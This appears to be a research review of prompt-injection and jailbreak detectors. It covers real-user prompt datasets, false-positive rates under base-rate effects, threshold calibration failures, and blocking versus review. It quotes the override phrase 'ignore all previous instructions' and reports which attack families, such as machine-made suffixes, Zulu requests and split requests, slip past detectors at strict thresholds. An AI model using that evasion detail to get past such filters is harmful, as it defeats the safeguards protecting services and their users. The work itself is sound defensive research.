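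Three of the ten most common templates contain the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", a standard sign of prompt injection, but follow it with harmless tasks such as describing a film or summarising a job advertisement. These three templates account for 72,825 conversations, or about 2.3% of the collection. A random reference set of 40,000 prompts would contain roughly 900 that use them, so real injections with the same opening might have near neighbours in the set and pass as normal.

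The exception to the late bursts is a template for writing instructions for the image generator Midjourney, which appears in 145,547 conversations. It matters for LENS because the later prompt that Seegmiller and Preum print as an example of change over time comes from this template. Removing duplicates doesn't remove it, since users fill it in with different ideas for pictures. Some of the shift that Seegmiller and Preum measured over time may come from the spread of this one template.

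The 39% figure covers only the simplest kind of automation. An AI agent that writes each prompt from scratch would rarely repeat 500 characters exactly, so this method would count its prompts as human. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that their definition probably misses other automated use. The figure also doesn't apply to other services, because people probably ran many of these scripts on WildChat because it was free.

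### Differences between countries

A 2025 OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a sample of ChatGPT conversations when the service had about 700 million weekly users. According to Karnam and colleagues' summary, most conversations were for practical guidance, finding information or writing, and use outside work grew faster than use for work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite the study's worldwide share of use for work as 27% and report 18.5% for their Indian participants. They attribute the difference to their younger sample, which includes many students.

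These general categories hide uses that matter locally. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also embedded the opening turns of each conversation with a Google encoder and clustered the embeddings separately for each country. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Health was the largest in India and Brazil, at 8.0% and 9.2%, and current affairs came second in Nigeria, at 7.0%. When they merged the clusters into ten broad themes, finance and earning money made up 17.7% of conversations in India but only 3.3% in Nigeria. Religion appeared as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan, so a detector that was strict with religious questions would raise most of its false alarms in those two countries.

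Use also varies by language within a country. In India, 88.6% of conversations in which users requested a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of expressive ones. Most of this gap came from differences in topic. If expressive use grows, more prompts will arrive in other languages, and language strongly affects where an encoder places them. The participants were paid online task workers, so none of these shares describes a whole country.

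The choice of dataset can affect the measured share of work use as much as the choice of country. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, classified 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat-4.8M and labelled 61.1% as related to work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's published worldwide figures. The same method applied to WildChat samples from other countries gave 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China. All five shares are above OpenAI's worldwide figure, which suggests that Australia's high share is partly due to the use of WildChat data. Only 60.7% of the Australian conversations were in English, so an analysis restricted to English, like LENS, would leave out much of this variation.

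Ma and colleagues also found a large change over time. Writing made up 53.7% of Australian conversations in November 2023. Self-expression, which includes greetings, games and role play, stayed mostly below 10% until late 2024, then reached 34.0% in January 2025 and 60.1% in June. The researchers suggest that people broadened their use as they grew familiar with ChatGPT.

Software may also explain the rise, which coincides with the bursts of templated prompts. The most common template makes the model chat as a character in a game. Conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns, as they would if a script opened a new conversation for every message. Ma and colleagues don't describe any step to remove templates, so a few programs may account for much of the increase.

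### Topic labels and embeddings

A detector reacts to changes in embeddings, and most of these studies measured something else.

| Study | Conversations | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Seegmiller and Preum | WildChat, 2023–24 | Embeddings of first prompts |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Bing Copilot, 2024, and WildChat | Labels for purpose and subject, sentence length |
| Zhu and colleagues | WildChat, 2023–24 | Wording of requests |
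| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Donated histories, 2022–26 | Labels, and shares of topics found by clustering embeddings |
| Karnam and colleagues | Donated histories, 2022–26 | Topic labels, with embeddings used only to group the labels |
| Ma and colleagues | Australian WildChat, 2023–25 | Labels for work, purpose and topic |

Labels can stay the same while embeddings move. If customers who used to type "fridge not cold" start writing three careful paragraphs with the model number and a request for a numbered list, the label is still a repair question. Labels can also change while embeddings barely move. An encoder would probably place "Is this filter dishwasher-safe?" close to "I can't believe this filter isn't dishwasher-safe", though the first is a request for information and the second is an expression of annoyance. The 13-point fall in Copilot's lookups could therefore correspond to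 a large or small shift in embedding space.

Even Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's clusters don't give distances between countries, because the researchers clustered each country's conversations separately and matched the results by keywords in the cluster names. Their embeddings also cover up to ten turns, including the model's replies, while a filter runs on the prompt before any reply exists. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella plan to give academic researchers controlled access to the conversations, who could then embed the prompts alone and measure how far those embeddings moved between 2022 and 2026.

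## Whether false-positive limits hold on real traffic

Changes in traffic matter mostly because they can push false alarms above the limit builders planned for. The rarer attacks are, the lower that limit must be.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a large service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 40%. The detector raises 9,999 false alarms to catch 40 attacks. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

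$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Here only 0.4% of alarms are real attacks. Catching every attack would raise that share only to 1%, so any large improvement has to come from a lower FPR. For half the alarms to be real at a TPR of 40%, the FPR would have to be 0.004%, or one false alarm per 25,000 benign prompts. By the earlier ranking argument, a threshold that strict needs about 25,000 calibration prompts.

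Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation that each day logs a million audit records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

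*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial-style filter, sets a simpler limit, an FPR of 1%, because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. But at the same FPR, the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. A detector with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 1% would be right in 29% of its alarms if one prompt in 100 were an attack, but in only 0.4% if one in 10,000 were.

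### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether detectors keep to their limits when builders calibrate them on curated prompts and then use them on real ones. Four of their five detectors use signals from inside the protected model:

- MTK compares a prompt with stored benign and malicious prompts at every layer.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how training on it would change the model's parameters, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
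- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the hidden states.
- A linear probe is a logistic regression trained on the hidden states of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts.

The fifth, windowed perplexity, is a baseline that measures how improbable stretches of the prompt are to a language model.

They ran each detector with four open models and set the threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, the curated set of instructions. MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. With Llama-2, MTK caught 92.9% of one kind of attack, compared with the 95% its developers had reported, so it worked roughly as published. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 benign ToxicChat prompts, which real users wrote. The table gives the resulting FPRs.

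| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK flagged between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many benign prompts as planned. HiddenDetect on Mistral was the only combination of detector and model that stayed within the limit, and it caught 3.7% of attacks. It was also the only one of the 20 combinations that flagged no more than 5% of 500 benign WildChat prompts.

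A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so some overshoot could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%. Of the 20 ToxicChat results, 16 exceed that.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation, because software decided which WildChat prompts were benign. With Llama-2, MTK flagged 20.0% of them. If its true FPR were 5%, about 16% of these prompts would have to be attacks, which seems far too many. Removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak also made little difference.

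The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the gap either. Each set of real prompts had about 1,000 prompts, five times as many as the Dolly set, so Tehabsim and colleagues also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples the size of the Dolly set. These thresholds still produced a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

Part of the gap comes from the detectors' reference data. MTK and the linear probe both learn from Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts resemble their reference data and get low scores, which lowers the threshold. Removing the stored prompts from the calibration set, as the study did, doesn't prevent this. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity, which don't use Dolly as reference data, also exceeded the limit on ToxicChat with every model.

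Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, but still imperfectly. A shop with no logs yet would therefore do better to calibrate on public prompts from real users than on curated instructions. However, both collections come from free, general-purpose chatbots, and WildChat has an unusual mix of users. Thresholds may transfer much better between these two collections than from either one to a shop whose customers ask about broken dishwashers.

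### Lower false alarms, fewer detections

Calibrating MTK on ToxicChat brought its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught far fewer attacks. Averaged over twelve attack families, its TPR fell from 96.5% to 57.0% with Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% with Llama-3. Much of the earlier TPR had come from a threshold that also flagged many honest users.

The averages hide large differences between families. The table shows some of MTK's worst results after recalibration, with one of its best for comparison.

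| Model | Attack family | AUROC | TPR at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | SAA, which adds a machine-made suffix | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Llama-2 | Requests in Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Mistral | Evolved jailbreak templates | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Mistral | Requests split into parts | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreaks found in the wild | 0.981 | 96.3% |

The published SAA prompts all make the same underlying request, so the misses might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a set of 850 different requests in the same format. MTK caught 11.2% of them with Llama-2, 0.7% with Llama-3 and 1.8% with Vicuna.

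A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can still miss almost every attack in a family, because the attacks can have nearly the same score and fall below the threshold together. With Llama-2, the SAA prompts scored higher than most benign prompts, but most of them were just below the threshold. Raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the TPR from 11.4% to 100%. At a service that receives a million prompts a day, the higher rate would add about 22,000 false alarms a day. Because the scores were so close to the threshold, a slightly different calibration sample could also have turned this failure into a success. The failure with Llama-3 is less sensitive to such changes.

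Detection is far lower still at a false-positive limit of 1%. The table shows the average TPR across the twelve families, with thresholds set on real prompts.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
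| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

No internal detector had a TPR above 41.6%, so the 40% in the opening example is close to the best result. AUROC was a poor indicator of TPR. With Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962, the highest of all, but caught fewer than one attack in five.

The 1% results are also imprecise. With 500 test prompts, an FPR of 1% is five false alarms, and the actual numbers ranged from two to ten. MTK's 36.9% with Vicuna came with ten false alarms, twice the limit.

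Combining detectors might help, since they miss different attacks. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt with three of the four models, even at a 1% false-positive limit, because the suffixes are improbable text, but it did worse on fluent attacks. The combined detectors' false alarms would add up, so each detector would need a stricter threshold.

### Changing the reference set

The reference set also affects detection. MTK's released code draws its bank of stored prompts at random, and Tehabsim and colleagues ran it with about 50 random seeds per model. With Mistral, detection of SAA prompts ranged from 0% to 100%, although the overall AUROC changed little. Detection varied just as widely when they kept the test prompts and the isolation forest fixed and redrew only the bank.

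The seeds that MTK's developers chose ranked first by average AUROC with three models and second with the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose them. But seeds picked without regard to the results would almost never rank so high, so the published figures are probably better than a typical user would get.

Redrawing a bank changes many prompts at once, so they also made controlled changes. They replaced 200 of the bank's 800 malicious prompts with prompts in the SAA format, refitted the detector and recalibrated the threshold to a false-positive rate of 5%. None of the added prompts appeared in the test. Each result is an average over three banks.

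| Model | SAA caught, before | SAA caught, after | Other attacks caught, before | Other attacks caught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

A control experiment used ordinary malicious prompts in place of the 200 SAA prompts. SAA detection stayed below 1% with Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the format of the SAA prompts caused the improvement. The control also lowered detection of other attacks with Llama-2 to 55.5%, so the SAA prompts did not cause the decline there. With Mistral, however, the control left detection of other attacks at 41.7%, while the SAA prompts reduced it to 9.5%.

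A builder who adds examples of a new attack to such a bank therefore can't assume that the detector still catches the old ones. A few flawed entries can also affect detection. With Llama-2, three badly formatted entries in the bank of 1,600 often ranked near SAA prompts, and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC for SAA.

The number of reference examples may matter less than their content. *HoloAegis* (2026) presents a guardrail that uses frozen representations and a set of reference anchors. As the number of anchors rose from 30 to 300, its AUROC stayed at 0.986 or 0.987 on ToxicChat's jailbreaks, but fell from 0.731 to 0.625 on XSTest. However, a stable AUROC can hide large changes in detection. MTK's overall AUROC barely changed while its detection of one family varied between none and all of it.

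### Tests of external embeddings

All the internal detectors in the audit need access to the protected model, so their results apply to filters with a separate encoder only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for the threshold because the quantile rule has the same weakness whatever produces the scores. Windowed perplexity, which doesn't use hidden states or gradients, also exceeded the false-positive limit. But the audit can't show how far a filter using embeddings from a model such as BGE-M3 would exceed it.

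Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would calibrate an embedding-based one-class detector on curated prompts and count its false alarms on individual prompts from real users. The closest study, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026), covers model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. It embedded queries with the small BGE encoder and calibrated seven detectors at the 95th percentile, using only benign queries.

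Their detectors score windows of 1,500 queries instead of single ones. The main method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares a window $Y$ with a benign batch $X$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two embeddings and each bar is an average over pairs. The result is near zero when queries from different batches are as similar as queries from the same batch.

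Across 14 pairings of an attack with a benign source, MMD flagged 0.3% of benign windows and Mahalanobis distance flagged 14.2%, although both had a target of 5%. The other five methods flagged between 7.3% and 16.8%. The rates varied this much even though the benign test queries came from the same source as the calibration queries, rather than from a new population.

Scoring whole windows may explain much of the overshoot. If a window's score is an average over its 1,500 queries, its random variation is about 39 times smaller ($\sqrt{1500}$) than a single query's, but any systematic difference between the calibration and test queries stays the same size. If the scores are normally distributed, a difference of 0.015 single-query standard deviations would raise the FPR from 5% to about 14% for windows, but only to about 5.2% for single queries.

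Another reason for MMD's low FPR is that Liu and colleagues set its threshold using single comparisons between two benign batches but score each new window by the average of 20 comparisons. An average varies less than a single comparison, so benign windows exceed the threshold less often than planned. Their results show that an embedding detector's FPR can be above or below its intended limit, but they don't include an FPR for a filter that classifies one prompt at a time.

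Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, did test single prompts with the same encoder, but they fed the embeddings to a two-class classifier. They trained this classifier and several others on 694 prompts from three public collections, then tested them on unseen prompts from those collections and on three new combinations of sources. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

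| Detector | Same sources as training | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 27.6% | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| BGE embeddings | 50.8% | 18.7% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| RoBERTa | 55.1% | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| DeBERTa | 74.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |

The 1% threshold is set using each test set itself, so the false-positive limit holds automatically. The table shows detection after ideal recalibration, which no live service could achieve. BGE embeddings did worst when the benign prompts came from NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. Counting words worked far better there, probably because the injections in that test use distinctive phrases.

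The figures for familiar sources are rough because each of those tests has only 40 benign prompts, compared with 339 to 1,993 in the other tests. A single false alarm would make the false-positive rate 2.5%, and the result depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring benign prompt.

### One threshold for several kinds of text

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released injection detectors, ProtectAI's and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. He set each detector's threshold for an FPR of 1% on 399 harmless prompts from a public injection dataset, then applied it to other harmless texts without recalibrating.

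| Harmless texts | ProtectAI | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration prompts | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompts from a jailbreak dataset | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

ProtectAI's detector met its false-positive limit almost exactly on one new source but exceeded it by a factor of about 40 on the next. A builder who checked only the prompts from the jailbreak dataset would have chosen the detector that does worst on emails. *Gate AI* suggests checking for this by finding the threshold that gives the target FPR on each source separately. If the thresholds differ widely, no single threshold suits all the sources.

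The strict limit also made the three detectors miss many attacks. Even on the dataset that supplied the calibration prompts, they missed 53% to 84%. On new kinds of attack, the share missed ranged from 1% for ordinary jailbreaks to 97% for instructions hidden in documents.

Biswas puts more weight on how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. He measures this as one minus the predicted probability of an attack, and the average over missed attacks was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. He concludes that the detectors are nearly certain when they miss. But every missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, and his thresholds lie between 0.004 and 0.028. The average therefore couldn't have been lower than 0.972, even if the missed attacks scored well above the detector's usual scores.

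The low scores still matter because a service that sent prompts to a second check only if their probability fell between, say, 0.3 and 0.7 would not send any of these attacks. It would have to base the range on how benign prompts score.

### Blocking, review and logging

In the opening example, a blocking detector stops about 250 benign prompts for every attack. Blocking is then worthwhile only if stopping one attack prevents at least as much harm as wrongly blocking 250 benign prompts causes. That might be true for an assistant that can transfer money, but probably not for a shop's chatbot that explains error codes.

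Many attacks would also have failed without a filter. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that an automatic judge had rated harmful and found that only three contained harmful content someone could act on. If the same proportion held for the attacks a filter stops, the filter would block more than 3,000 benign prompts for each usable harmful answer it prevented.

A wrong block is worse for the user than a wrong refusal by the model. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing, whereas a blocked prompt never reaches the model. The customer with the legal paragraph could try again in plainer words, but would need to know what was wrong with the first version, and a distance score doesn't include that information.

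Blocking does less damage when other material can replace what the filter removes. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) tests gates that drop suspicious documents before a chatbot reads them. With the best gate, Kev, the chatbot answered 86.2% of harmless queries, compared with 87.3% without a defence. Another gate's false positives lowered that share by ten percentage points.

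Kev's results also show how sharply false positives can rise when the threshold is lowered. At a threshold of 0.5, 16.8% of attacks succeeded and the gate wrongly dropped 2.2% of harmless texts containing commands. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 reduced successful attacks to 10.2% but raised the FPR to 27.4%. Combining Kev at 0.5 with other defences let only 5.7% of attacks succeed, which reduced the need for such a strict gate.

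Sending flagged prompts to staff moves much of the burden from users to the service. At one minute per alarm, the 10,039 alarms in the opening example take 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and each attack they find takes over four hours of reading. A service that planned for an FPR of 5% would need about 104 people, but it would need 525 at the 25.2% that MTK reached with Vicuna. Users still have to wait if the service holds their prompts for review. If it answers first and reviews later, the attacks get through.

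A second model could handle most of the alarms. Suppose it clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the attacks. Staff would then see 500 false alarms and 36 attacks, which is about nine hours of work. The 60 attacks that never triggered an alarm would still be missed. But the second model has to be good at the prompts that the first could not classify reliably. When Akinrele and Gowda passed uncertain prompts from their BGE classifier to detectors that rely on wording and hand-written rules, the TPR at an FPR of 1% on familiar sources fell from 50.8% to 5.8% in one version and to 0% in another.

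*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) compares the embedding of each reply with that of a reference reply in the intended style. If the distance is large, the system escalates the case for review instead of blocking it. It logs each alarm's trigger and the action taken, and uses confirmed false positives as training examples. A self-adjusting threshold could use the same labels.

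Logging alone affects users only by reducing their privacy somewhat, but it doesn't stop the attack. Its main advantage is that staff can look for repeated alarms from the same account. Suppose the million daily prompts come from 200,000 users who write five each, and 20 of those users send only attacks. With the same FPR of 1% and TPR of 40%, about two honest users and six attackers a day would trigger three or more alarms, so staff would examine about eight accounts instead of 10,000 prompts.

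That calculation assumes alarms are independent, which they often aren't. Someone who always writes like a lawyer would trigger alarms day after day, and an attacker whose method the detector misses would trigger none. Attackers can also spread their prompts over many accounts.

A service can log, review and block prompts with one detector by giving each response its own threshold. It might log the most unusual 1% of benign prompts, review the top 0.1% and block only the top 0.004%. But stricter thresholds need far more calibration data and catch far fewer attacks, as MTK's own tests showed even under easier conditions than real traffic.
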